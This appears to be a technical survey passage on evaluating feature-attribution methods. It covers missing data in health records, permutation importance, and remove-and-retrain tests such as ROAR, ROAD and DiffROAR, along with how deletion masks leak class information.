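Doctors order tests for a reason, so the existence of a result can be as informative as its value. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals within a year, using each of 272 common laboratory tests separately to predict whether a patient would be alive three years later. After adjusting for age, sex and race, merely having had the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272. For 211 of these, tested patients were more likely to die. The other 22, for which tested patients were more likely to survive, included cholesterol and prostate tests, which the hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

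The team then compared how well each test's result and its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind) predicted survival. One or both improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them. For example, doctors rarely order a blood test at 4 a.m. unless they are worried about the patient. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at that hour, 85.4% survived, compared with 93.0% of those whose count at 4 p.m. was abnormally low and 91.4% of those whose count was abnormally high.

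Each model used only one kind of test, so the study does not show how much the timing of tests would add to a complete medical record. But it suggests that replacing test results with random numbers, while leaving the gaps and times in place, would remove only part of the information in a laboratory table.

Deleting every incomplete row removes the gaps but changes which patients are in the data. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Severely ill patients, in the fourth class of a standard scale of physical health, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients, in the first class. Keeping only patients with plenty of data would therefore select for sick ones. Testing frequency can also distort the values themselves. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for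 circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that was at least partly due to more frequent sampling of the sickest.

Whether a model should use missing entries depends on why entries will be missing when it is in use. A missing P/F ratio is a legitimate cue in a hospital where doctors still skip the measurement for healthy patients, but it becomes a shortcut if the model is used in a hospital that measures everyone. Some gaps are likely to keep their meaning, such as those in *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026), where the result of a security check is missing because the check did not apply. Gaps made by an editor come from preparing the training data, so any rule based on them will fail unless someone edits new cases in the same way.

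Deleted values and values that were never measured can look identical in a table. Suppose a researcher blanks the P/F ratios of some very sick patients and uses the same code as for unmeasured ones. A model retrained on this table would learn that a missing ratio is less reassuring than it really is. A separate code would keep the two groups apart but make the deletions easy for the model to detect. A record of which blanks are artificial at least lets the researcher check later whether they predict the label.

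### Permuting a column or deleting it

Of the methods for measuring how important a column is to a model, permutation importance takes the least compute. It shuffles the column's values among the rows of a dataset and measures how much worse the existing model does. Because the model is not retrained, it cannot learn an edit trace.

Shuffled values may not fit the rest of the row. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a table that also records sex would produce rows describing pregnant men. The model was not trained on such rows, so its predictions for them are little evidence of how it treats real ones.

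To measure the resulting error, they simulated data in which the outcome was a weighted sum of ten columns plus a little noise. The first five columns had equal weights, so they should have ranked as equally important, and they did when all the columns were independent. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a column with a weight 20% higher. Linear models still ranked the columns correctly, because a straight-line rule learned from the real rows also holds for the impossible ones.

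Retraining avoids the impossible rows. Hooker and Mentch tried deleting the column and training a new model, and also shuffling it and training a new model on the shuffled data. The two methods agreed on the order of importance, but both gave the first two columns less importance when they were correlated, because each could replace the other. For a linear model, the importance of column j after deletion is approximately

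β_j² Σ δ_ij²,

where β_j is the column's weight and δ_ij is the part of its value in row i that the other columns cannot predict. If two columns have a correlation of 0.9 and are unrelated to the rest, δ accounts for 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the column's variance. Deleting one of them therefore appears to matter only 19% as much as it would if they were independent. With two identical columns, deleting either one costs nothing, even if the original model relied on it heavily.

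The choice of method also changed the results on real data about hourly bicycle rentals. Hooker and Mentch found that temperature was among the more important columns under ordinary permutation, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and retrained the model. Other columns, such as the season, probably supplied much of the same information. Both results can be correct, because ordinary permutation measures how much the existing model relies on a column, while retraining measures how much a new model would lose without it. Hooker and Mentch suggest removing correlated columns together and then retraining to measure what the group contributes. A later version of the paper, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), has a subtitle that begins "variable importance requires at least one more model".

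Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, keep the original classifier instead of retraining it and make the shuffled values more realistic. In one of their methods, they transform each column to follow a normal distribution, use an extra model to predict the column of interest from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back to the original scale. They prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the originals if a Gaussian copula describes how the columns are related, which may not be true of real tables.

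Realistic values would also matter when an editor replaces cells in only some rows. A value taken from elsewhere in the column looks ordinary on its own, but it can conflict with the rest of the row, for example by recording a man as pregnant, and so reveal that the row was edited. If such conflicts were more common in one class, a retrained model could use them to predict the class. Values that fit the rest of the row should be harder to detect, though Borgonovo and colleagues did not test this.

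### Testing explanations by deleting cells

Permutation importance gives each column one score for the whole table. An attribution method can score the same column high in one row and low in another. Many such methods compare the row with a baseline, a set of reference values that stand for missing features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that the choice of baseline determines what counts as the absence of a feature. People often use black as the baseline for images. The equivalent in a table is zero, but zero may be a real category or an extreme value.

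In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared baselines for four attribution methods on five tables, including spam and credit card fraud data. They replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured how much worse the model did, without retraining it. By this test, baselines drawn from the training data did well, as did the original row with a little noise added. The most distant row in the data and random values from each column's full range often did little better than a random baseline. They suggest that baselines work better when they resemble real data.

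A constant baseline was also competitive. This may still fit the explanation, because the team had rescaled the continuous columns to a mean of zero. If the constant was zero, as it often is, it was also the average value of those columns.

Results obtained without retraining cannot include edit traces, but a fill value can still mislead a fixed model. In Chen and colleagues' data, a P/F ratio of 323.6, the mean, usually meant that the patient had healthy lungs. If a researcher replaced a sick patient's ratio with this value, the model would predict a lower risk. The change would look like evidence that the ratio had been important for that patient, but part of it would come from what the model had learned about the fill value.

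*AGOP-IxG* (2026), a recent study of attribution on tables, does include retraining. It applies ROAR to two public datasets, one for predicting high income and the other for predicting credit card default. The test averages the attribution scores over all training rows to get one ranking of the columns, rather than choosing different cells to delete in each row. It then replaces the top 5% to 50% of columns with their training means, in both the training and test sets, and trains a new model. Because every row is edited in the same way, the edit leaves no trace that could reveal the label.

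Proxies can still distort the results. The income table has 104 columns because it splits categories such as occupation into separate yes/no columns. If every occupation has its own column, deleting the one for "sales" removes no information, since a row with "no" for all the other occupations must belong to a salesperson. A method that correctly ranked that column first would get no credit until the test also deleted related columns. Averaging the scores also prevents the test from assessing whether a method explains individual rows correctly, which is often the reason for using one.

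Direct evidence that retrained models pick up edit traces is thinner for tabular data than for images. Chen and colleagues found that models learn from fill values, but the missing entries came from medical practice and record-keeping rather than deliberate edits. *AGOP-IxG* reports retraining after a deliberate edit, but that edit could not leave a trace in individual rows. Tabular data lacks an experiment like Meister and colleagues' on silhouettes, in which a classifier is trained on the mask alone.

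Such an experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could blank the highest-scoring cells in each row, train one model on the edited table, and train another on only the binary mask. The researcher could then check whether the first model relied on the mask by taking complete test rows from one class and applying masks from the other, as in the swap of QLEACE maps.

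## Remove-and-retrain tests of explanations and the label information in their masks

The ROAR test in *AGOP-IxG* deleted the same columns from every row. Tests on photographs usually delete different pixels from each image, so the masks can leak class information.

### How ROAR works

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced ROAR in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. (This is not the Hooker who worked with Mentch on permutation.) The test has five steps:

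1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Use an attribution method to score every pixel of every training and test image.
3. Rank the pixels within each image by score.
4. Replace the top 10% with the average colour of the dataset, in both the training and test images. Make further versions with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on each edited training set and measure its accuracy on the matching test set.

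A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better attribution method. The team trained five ResNet-50 networks on each version and averaged the results to allow for chance. They compared each method with a random ranking and an edge filter, which ranks pixels by local contrast. Neither uses the classifier, so a method that explains the classifier should beat both.

Remove-and-retrain tests retrain the classifier because a drop in accuracy may only show that the edited images differ from the training images. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points, so most of the original drop had little to do with lost information. Label information in the masks cannot explain the recovery, because the masks were random.

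The team also tested artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and deliberately ranked the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until the deletions reached the informative features, which correctly showed that the ranking was the worst possible.

### What Hooker and colleagues found

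In the remove-and-retrain test, three basic methods each did about as well as a random ranking of pixels, or worse. The gradient measures how much the classifier's output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Integrated gradients adds up such measurements along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation is a version of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. On the bird photographs in Birdsnap and the food photographs in Food-101, guided backpropagation did slightly better than random with 10% of the pixels deleted, but worse at every higher percentage.

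SmoothGrad, which averages the scores from several noisy copies of an image, did not help much. SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance, did far better than random.

The team also ran the test in the opposite order, called Keep And Retrain. It deletes the least relevant pixels first (LeRF), so a good explanation should keep accuracy high. They found that it separated the methods poorly and did not pursue it. The table compares accuracy on Birdsnap under the two orders when only 10% of the pixels remain. Accuracy on unedited images was 66.7%.

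| Ranking | Highest-ranked 10% kept (higher is better) | Lowest-ranked 10% kept (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.2% | 38.1% |
| Edge filter | 44.8% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 57.5% | 56.1% |
| Guided backpropagation | 62.6% | 59.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 62.6% | 60.3% |
| SmoothGrad (of the gradient) | 64.6% | 65.0% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (of the gradient) | 55.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad (of the gradient) | 55.0% | 9.2% |

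The two columns repeat the same experiment for a random ranking, so differences of about a point mean little. SmoothGrad has the best score in the first column and the worst in the second. A network could do almost as well with only the tenth of the pixels that SmoothGrad ranks least important as with the whole photograph.

The signs of the scores are part of the explanation. A pixel with a strongly negative score is evidence against the class, so it influences the classifier even though the ranking puts it last. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of the three basic methods before ranking, the methods did slightly better than random.

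### Why accuracy may survive without an edit trace

Hooker and colleagues caution that a drop in accuracy is easier to interpret than no drop. If accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were probably informative. If it doesn't, they may have been uninformative, or other pixels may contain the same information, in which case accuracy may not fall until the last copy is deleted. The team therefore measured accuracy at several levels of deletion and looked for sudden drops.

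A reviewer of the paper raised a related problem in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019). Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits relies entirely on a decoy in the corner of each image. A correct explanation highlights the corner, which ROAR then deletes. The new classifier learns to read the digit instead, so accuracy stays high and the correct explanation gets a bad score. The digit is a substitute cue here, even though it is the one the developers wanted the classifier to use. The reviewer also asked more broadly what ROAR measures, since people want to explain the model they have and ROAR trains new ones. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge the difference but argue that a drop in accuracy is still good evidence that the deleted pixels mattered to the original model.

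One Birdsnap result suggests that something besides the redundant pixels and substitute cues already in the images improved accuracy. With guided backpropagation, accuracy rose from 55.5% with half of the pixels deleted to 59.8% with 90% deleted. If the test had deleted the same pixels from every image, deleting 90% could not have left more information than deleting half. But the deleted pixels differed between images, so the new pattern of gaps may have contained information the network could use. The sparser images may also just have been easier to learn from.

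### Training on the masks alone

Rong and colleagues directly tested how much class information the masks contain, using CIFAR-10 and eight attribution methods: integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, and the SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions of each. For each method, they trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, which show the pixels the test would delete but not their colours. With masks from the SmoothGrad version of integrated gradients (IG-SG), the network identified the object almost 80% of the time, compared with about 85% for a ResNet-18 trained on the full images and 10% for guessing.

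The masks can only affect ROAR if the retrained classifier can detect them. To test whether masks are detectable, the team trained a small network with three convolutional layers to classify each pixel as original or filled in. When the fill was a constant colour, the network made almost no mistakes. In the leakage identity, the mask information is then large and the mitigator is close to zero.

These two experiments show that a retrained network could rely on the masks, but not that it does. It seems to use only some of the information in them. When the team deleted the pixels that IG-SG ranked highest and retrained on the edited images, accuracy did not exceed 75.6% at any level of deletion. That is lower than the accuracy with masks alone, even though the edited images show the masks almost perfectly and also contain the remaining pixels.

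The best evidence that the networks do use the masks comes from keeping the same IG-SG masks and changing only the fill, from a constant colour to values estimated from neighbouring pixels, which are harder to detect. The table shows the effect with half of each image deleted.

| Half that remains | Constant fill | Less visible fill |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked pixels | 75.0% | 67.5% |
| Highest-ranked pixels | 81.3% | 81.3% |

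With the lowest-ranked half remaining, accuracy fell by more than 7 points, although the network had the same original pixels as before. The networks seem to have relied on the visible mask when the remaining pixels were poor evidence and hardly needed it otherwise. If the new fill had simply made images harder to learn from, accuracy should have fallen in the second row too.

### Grainy and smooth masks

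Others who ran ROAR have explained the remaining accuracy without mentioning the masks as a cue. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) looked at CIFAR-10 and Birdsnap images after deleting half the pixels. The gradient and integrated gradients produced grainy masks that left the object recognisable. Grad-CAM produced smooth maps that covered the object completely, and accuracy fell much further.

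*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar split on CIFAR-10. With integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and DeepSHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Grad-CAM was among the methods that did better. When the team smoothed the maps from their own method, its score improved to about Grad-CAM's level.

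In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) isolated the effect of mask shape by comparing two kinds of random deletion on CUB-200, another collection of bird photographs. One deleted scattered pixels, and the other deleted a single rectangle of the same total area.

| Share of pixels deleted | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
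| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Neither kind of mask depends on the image or the label, so leakage does not contribute to this difference. Scattered deletions leave each missing pixel's neighbours visible, and these usually have nearly the same colour as the missing pixel, whereas a rectangle can hide a whole bird.

Smooth masks can therefore get a good ROAR score without explaining the classifier any better. Song and colleagues blurred the maps from several attribution methods, without using the image or the classifier, and ran ROAR again on three datasets. By the data processing inequality, blurring a map cannot add information about the classifier, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Another smoothing filter improved it in 74.

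They also give an example in which the score improves even though the explanation loses all information about the classifier. An image has two pixels, each randomly black or white, and the label is the colour of the first. The explanation selects the first pixel for one model and the second for another, so the model can be identified from the selected pixel. A rule that always selects the first pixel doesn't depend on the model at all, but it gets a perfect score because deleting that pixel always removes the information that determines the label.

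Graininess does not explain everything, however. A random scatter of pixels is as grainy as a mask can be, but in Hooker and colleagues' Birdsnap experiment, a network retrained on a random tenth of the pixels reached only 38% accuracy, compared with 65% for SmoothGrad's lowest-ranked tenth. Either the SmoothGrad pixels contained much more of the bird, or their arrangement gave the network a clue to the species, or both. ROAR's accuracy figure cannot separate these explanations.

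### How leakage can reverse a verdict

When a mask leaks label information, the retrained model's accuracy stays higher whether the most or least relevant pixels are deleted first. This makes an explanation method look worse in a most-relevant-first (MoRF) test and better in a least-relevant-first (LeRF) test.

Rong and colleagues found this pattern in IG-SG, the method whose masks revealed the most. They ranked integrated gradients (IG) and its three variants by ROAR with a constant fill:

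| Place | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | IG | IG-SG |
| 2 | IG with VarGrad | IG |
| 3 | IG with SmoothGrad-Squared | IG with SmoothGrad-Squared |
| 4 | IG-SG | IG with VarGrad |

On CIFAR-10, IG-SG ranked worst when the most relevant pixels were removed first (MoRF) and best when the least relevant were removed first. SmoothGrad's rank had also reversed between the two orders in the Birdsnap results. With the less visible fill, IG-SG ranked best in the MoRF test too, and the two orders gave the same ranking of methods. This is good evidence that the visible masks had caused the reversal on CIFAR-10, but the signs of the scores could account for much of the reversal on Birdsnap.

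The ranking conflicts with that of Hooker and colleagues in another respect. They found SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad far better than plain integrated gradients on larger photographs, whereas here both did worse than plain integrated gradients in either order. A ROAR ranking from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to the ranking on another.

Rong and colleagues compared the two orders across all eight methods using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. With constant fill and retraining, the correlation was −0.01. On Food-101 it was −0.26, so methods that did well in one order tended to do somewhat worse in the other.

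The low correlation alone does not prove that leakage caused it. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was just as low (0.01) when the team tested the original classifier without retraining, and that classifier had no chance to learn what the masks mean. The unfamiliar look of the edited images may have caused the low correlation in that case. The two orders also test somewhat different skills. Rong and colleagues point out that one method may be particularly good at identifying irrelevant pixels, so perfect agreement might not be desirable.

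### Explaining the true class or the predicted class

A ROAR edit depends on the label if the attribution method explains the true class, but only on the input if the method explains the class the original model predicts.

Published descriptions of ROAR differ on which class is explained. Hooker and colleagues define their scores for "the output activation of interest" and do not specify the class. Rong and colleagues compute the mask from the model and the image to explain the prediction, which implies the predicted class. Song and colleagues specify in their ROAR pseudocode that the class with the highest output is explained, for both training and test images.

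*GANMEX* (2020) introduces a method for explaining why an image belongs to one class rather than another, and tests it on pairs of classes. The true class determines which explanation map is used to edit each image. For a cat-and-dog pair, the test deletes the evidence for "cat rather than dog" from cat pictures and the evidence for "dog rather than cat" from dog pictures. If the two kinds of map look different, a new classifier can learn to tell them apart and infer the class. This leakage would raise accuracy and count against the method being tested, so it cannot easily explain why the GANMEX explanations scored well.

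Masks that explain the predicted class differ from masks that explain the true class only for images that the original model gets wrong. A network usually classifies nearly all its training images correctly, so the training masks will be almost the same either way, and a retrained network could learn from them that a certain kind of mask means "dog". The masks differ more often in the test set, where Rong and colleagues' original classifier was right on 84.5% of images. A new network that could read the explained class from each mask, and used nothing else, would score 100% if the masks explained the true class, but only 84.5% if they explained the original classifier's predictions, because it would repeat that classifier's mistakes.

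Explaining the predicted class is therefore the better choice, and it avoids the absurd result that deleting pixels adds information about the label. But it does not eliminate leakage. An accuracy of 84.5% after deletion would suggest that the deleted pixels had not mattered.

### DiffROAR

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) argue that testing only one end of a ranking is not enough to judge it. They propose DiffROAR, which subtracts one retrained accuracy from another:

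DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels kept − accuracy with only the bottom k% kept.

A positive value means the highly ranked pixels are more useful for predicting the class than the low-ranked ones. A random ranking scores zero on average.

They used it to evaluate gradients as explanations on four image datasets. They took the gradient for the predicted class and ranked pixels by its absolute value. For ordinary networks, the gradients passed at every level on house numbers, but on some other data they ranked less useful pixels above more useful ones. The gradients of networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to their input passed much more consistently.

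At k = 50%, DiffROAR largely corrects for informative masks, although it was not designed to. The two versions of an image delete complementary halves of its pixels, so each mask determines the other and both versions have the same mask information. With a constant fill, the mitigator is close to zero in both, so by the leakage identity, subtracting one outcome from the other cancels the mask information and leaves the difference in feature information.

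Rong and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. The table compares the SmoothGrad versions of integrated gradients and guided backpropagation when half of each image is deleted and filled with a constant value.

| Method | Bottom half kept (the MoRF test) | Top half kept | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 75.0% | 81.3% | +6.4 |
| Guided backpropagation | 73.4% | 69.8% | −3.5 |

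The pixels that guided backpropagation ranks in the top half are less useful than those it ranks in the bottom half, while integrated gradients correctly ranks the more useful pixels in the top half. Yet guided backpropagation appears to outperform integrated gradients in the MoRF test, where lower scores are better.

The cancellation is exact only for information measured in bits, not for accuracy. If the masks fully revealed the class, a classifier could reach 100% accuracy on both versions, and the difference would be zero however good the ranking was. At other values of k, the two masks are no longer complements of each other. For example, the top 10% of pixels might form the outline of a bird and the bottom 10% a patch of sky. The first mask would then reveal more about the class and inflate the score.

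Shah and colleagues discuss what they call feature leakage, which is a fault in the explanation itself. They consider it a key shortcoming of ROAR that the correct explanation for real photographs is unknown, so they built images for which they knew it. Each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a meaningless pattern in the other, in random order, and only the digit determined the class. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both halves. Shah and colleagues attribute this to other images in the dataset that had the digit where this one had the pattern. Feature leakage therefore occurs between the explanations of different images, whereas in class information leakage the mask passes information about the class to the retrained classifier.

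### Recursive ROAR for text

A film review that calls the film "great" and says the writer "really liked it" is redundant because it gives the verdict twice. If a classifier uses only "great", a correct explanation highlights only that word. ROAR then deletes "great", and the new classifier learns to use "liked".

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) address this with Recursive ROAR in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They mask the 10% of words ranked most important, retrain, and compute the explanation again from the new model. If the explanation method works, it should now highlight "liked", which is then masked. They repeat this until every word is masked. On the artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used, the recursive version reproduced the ideal result, while ordinary ROAR fell short.

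They then tested four attribution methods on eight text datasets, using one older and one newer type of language model. No method was consistently best. On medical notes about diabetes, which contain a lot of redundant information, the gradient beat random deletion only in the recursive version of ROAR. This is a clear case of ordinary ROAR underrating a method because of information left in the text.

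Recomputing the explanations addresses remaining signal and substitute cues, but not edit traces. Madsen and colleagues replace each deleted word with a special mask token instead of closing the gap, because the length of a text may itself be informative. They also measure accuracy when every word is masked, which shows how much a model can learn from the length and from anything the procedure leaves unmasked. However, the mask token never occurs in ordinary text, so the new model can detect exactly which positions are masked.

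Repeating the procedure may make the problem worse if the masked positions depend on the class. For example, the retrained model might start to rely on a mask token near the end of a review. A good explanation would highlight that token, but it is already masked, so the procedure cannot remove the cue. Each round then adds more mask tokens whose positions depend on the previous model. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. A classifier trained on the positions alone, as in Rong and colleagues' experiment, would show how much they reveal about the class. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) keeps the recursive deletion but drops the retraining, so no new model learns from the masks.

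### How far a ROAR score can be trusted

ROAR is still a standard test of attribution methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes this kind of retraining in its survey of ways to judge such methods, but notes that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which methods are most faithful. There is a good case for retraining, because without it a random deletion on ImageNet looked almost as destructive as erasing the whole picture. No later criticism of ROAR has solved that problem.

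The evidence for a method is strongest when it does well in the MoRF order, because leakage keeps accuracy up and so cannot explain a large drop. The main alternative explanation is that the masks are smooth. Assigning the method's own masks to images at random would be a better baseline for testing this than scattered random pixels, because the reassigned masks keep their texture but have no connection to the image or its label. If the original masks lower accuracy no more than the reassigned ones do, the shape of the masks is enough to explain the score.

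A poor MoRF score is much weaker evidence than a good one. The method may have chosen the wrong pixels, but the new classifier may also have found the same information elsewhere, switched to another cue, or learned to predict the label from the masks. Hooker and colleagues' measurements are sound, but their conclusion that popular methods are no better than random is therefore too strong as a judgement on the explanations. In the LeRF order, a good score is the more doubtful one. Training a classifier on the masks alone is a useful check in both cases. If it does nearly as well as one trained on the edited images, the test may provide little information about the pixels that remain.

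## Less visible fill-ins, tests without retraining, and the biases that remain

A classifier can exploit the masks in ROAR because it can detect them and learn during retraining which class they go with. Rong and colleagues therefore designed ROAD (RemOve And Debias), a revised test that makes the masks harder to detect and skips retraining. Skipping retraining saves a lot of time but brings back the problem it was meant to solve, and a bias toward smooth explanations remains after both changes.

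### Filling a pixel from its neighbours

ROAD relies on the similarity of neighbouring pixels. In CIFAR-10, the correlation between a pixel and the one directly beside it is 0.89, and between diagonal neighbours it is 0.82. ROAD sets each deleted pixel to a weighted average of the eight pixels around it:

x = (sum of the four direct neighbours) / 6 + (sum of the four diagonal neighbours) / 12.

The weights add up to 1, and a direct neighbour counts twice as much as a diagonal one.

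Often some of the neighbours are missing too, so ROAD sets up one equation for each deleted pixel and solves them together. Each equation involves at most eight other unknowns, so a computer can solve the system quickly even when much of the image is gone.

For example, suppose the brightness of an image increases steadily from left to right, with columns of 60, 80, 100 and 120. An editor deletes two adjacent pixels, a and b, whose values were 80 and 100. Putting the known neighbours into the formula gives

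a = 63.3 + b/6 and b = 86.7 + a/6,

and the solution is a = 80 and b = 100. The fill has restored the original values exactly. It does worse at sharp edges and in fine textures, where a pixel can differ a lot from its surroundings.

Finally, ROAD adds a little random noise (standard deviation 0.1) to the filled pixels. Without it, every filled pixel would exactly equal the weighted average of its neighbours, which is rare for natural pixels, and a network could learn to detect that. Rong and colleagues tested the fill with the small network they had trained to tell filled pixels from original ones. The new fill was much harder for the network to detect than a constant colour, but easier than an ideal fill would be.

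### Agreement between tests, and the saving in time

ROAD's fill made the rankings of the eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 much more consistent. The table gives the rank correlations between pairs of tests.

| Tests compared | Constant fill | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF and LeRF, both with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| MoRF and LeRF, both without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, both MoRF | 0.15 | 0.84 |
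| With and without retraining, both LeRF | 0.09 | 0.94 |

The fill probably helps for different reasons in the first two rows. With retraining, it hides the masks better, while without retraining, it gives the original classifier images that look more like its training images.

The last two rows support skipping the retraining. With ROAD's fill, the original classifier ranks the methods almost as a retrained one would, and evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 for ROAR on the same hardware. Nearly all of the time saved comes from not retraining, since a constant fill without retraining took 18 seconds.

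However, agreement between tests does not show that either is right, because two tests with the same fault could produce the same wrong ranking. The eight methods are also all variations on integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, so the correlations may not hold for methods that work differently.

### How a fixed classifier reacts to gaps

Without retraining, a drop in accuracy may only reflect the classifier's reaction to the gaps. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, call this distortion missingness bias. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel patches of ImageNet photographs and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on them. As they removed more patches, its predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the model's predictions had little to do with the content.

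The network used an edit trace, as a retrained classifier does, but it had learned nothing from edited images. It presumably applied what it had already learned about crosswords to a pattern of black squares.

This can make a deletion test useless. Jain and colleagues tested explanations from LIME, an attribution method that switches regions of an image off in many combinations and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. They deleted the regions that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the ResNet-50 changed its prediction. They repeated the test with explanations of a second ResNet-50, explanations of a different type of network, and random rankings. Predictions changed at about the same rate in all four cases, so the test could not distinguish an explanation of the network from a random ranking.

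The bias also affected LIME's explanations, because LIME has to fill the regions it switches off. When the team generated explanations with eight different fill colours, the top-ranked regions for the ResNet-50 matched across colours barely more often than randomly chosen regions would.

The bias can reverse a comparison. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian and Feizi removed patches from photographs in three orders, using existing maps of which regions matter most for each class. Each score below is the area under the curve of a ResNet-50's accuracy against the share of patches removed, which is roughly its average accuracy over all levels of deletion. The last row shows layer masking, their own method of removing patches.

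| How patches were removed | Random order | Most important first | Least important first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black fill | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey fill | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

With a black or grey fill, removing random patches did more damage than removing the most important ones. An attribution method that correctly identified the important regions would therefore have looked worse than chance. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that the scattered squares left by random removal resemble a maze or crossword, while important patches tend to form a solid area. When they divided the photographs into irregular regions that followed the content, removing the most important regions did the most damage, even with a black fill.

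### Leaving the gap out of the computation

The reaction to a fill colour disappears if the network never processes the missing region. This is easy to arrange with a vision transformer, which cuts an image into squares and turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that represents the square and its position. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens for the squares they wanted to remove. The transformer kept most of its original predictions even when large parts of the image were missing, and when a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. Its own LIME explanations now also did better in the deletion test than random explanations or those of other networks.

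Dropping tokens still reveals the mask, however, because the remaining tokens keep their positions. A transformer retrained on such images could in principle learn to predict the class from which squares are missing. The method therefore suits tests with a fixed network, but would not by itself prevent leakage in ROAR.

Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 have no tokens to drop, because they slide small filters over a complete grid of pixels. Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking approximates the same effect by passing the mask through the network along with the image. Before each filter, it extends the visible area a few pixels into the gap by averaging neighbouring values, so that the filter doesn't respond to an artificial edge. After the filter, it keeps only outputs that depend on at least one visible pixel. When the network averages over the image near the end, layer masking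 includes only the visible part. With half the patches removed at random, the ResNet-50 still classified more than 70% of images correctly.

They also tested whether a fixed network can recognise an object from the shape of its hole. They removed the object in each photograph, then cut the mask into quarters, moved each quarter to the opposite corner, and removed those areas instead. If the outline helps, the network should do better than expected with the intact mask. For sunglasses and obelisks, moving the quarters changed accuracy much less with black or grey fill than with layer masking, which suggests that the network was recognising these objects partly from their filled outlines.

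The comparison is flawed because moving the quarters also uncovers part of the object. Layer masking helps a network use whatever is visible, which may explain some of its larger difference. Accuracy with the intact masks is more direct evidence. It was lowest under layer masking, where the network had neither a colour nor a sharp outline to use.

Fill colours can also cause a network to misclassify images. With black fill, the network often classified the prairie grouse as a black grouse. A researcher could wrongly conclude from such errors that the background contained no useful information about the bird.

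Training with grey patches makes a network much less sensitive to grey areas. Jain and colleagues found that a ResNet retrained with random patches missing largely lost its missingness bias. But a network trained this way can still recognise a particular gap. Balasubramanian and Feizi tested a ResNet-50 after similar training, and it still seemed to use the shape of the hole for some classes, including sunglasses.

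### Retraining only the last layer

Cai and colleagues propose a compromise between using a fixed classifier and training a new one. They keep the features an explanation ranks highest, replace the rest, and retrain only the last layer of the original network. The earlier layers, which turn pixels into more abstract features, don't change, so the test stays closer to the network that the explanation describes. The last layer can still adjust to the edited images. Using a tenth of the training data for a tenth as many passes makes the test about 100 times faster than full retraining.

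They keep the highest-ranked features because ROAR leaves features with strongly negative scores in the image, and those features may lie on the object. For example, a patch of fur might add a little evidence for "cat" and a lot for "dog". Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the fur can then lower the probability of "cat" and get a negative score, even though it is part of the cat in the picture.

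Cai and colleagues found that the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all did worse than random deletion under ROAR on three small image datasets when 90% of the features were deleted. When they kept the highest-ranked 10% instead, integrated gradients did best on all three datasets, whether they retrained the whole network or only part of it. They consider this the correct result because integrated gradients has the strongest theoretical justification of the three methods.

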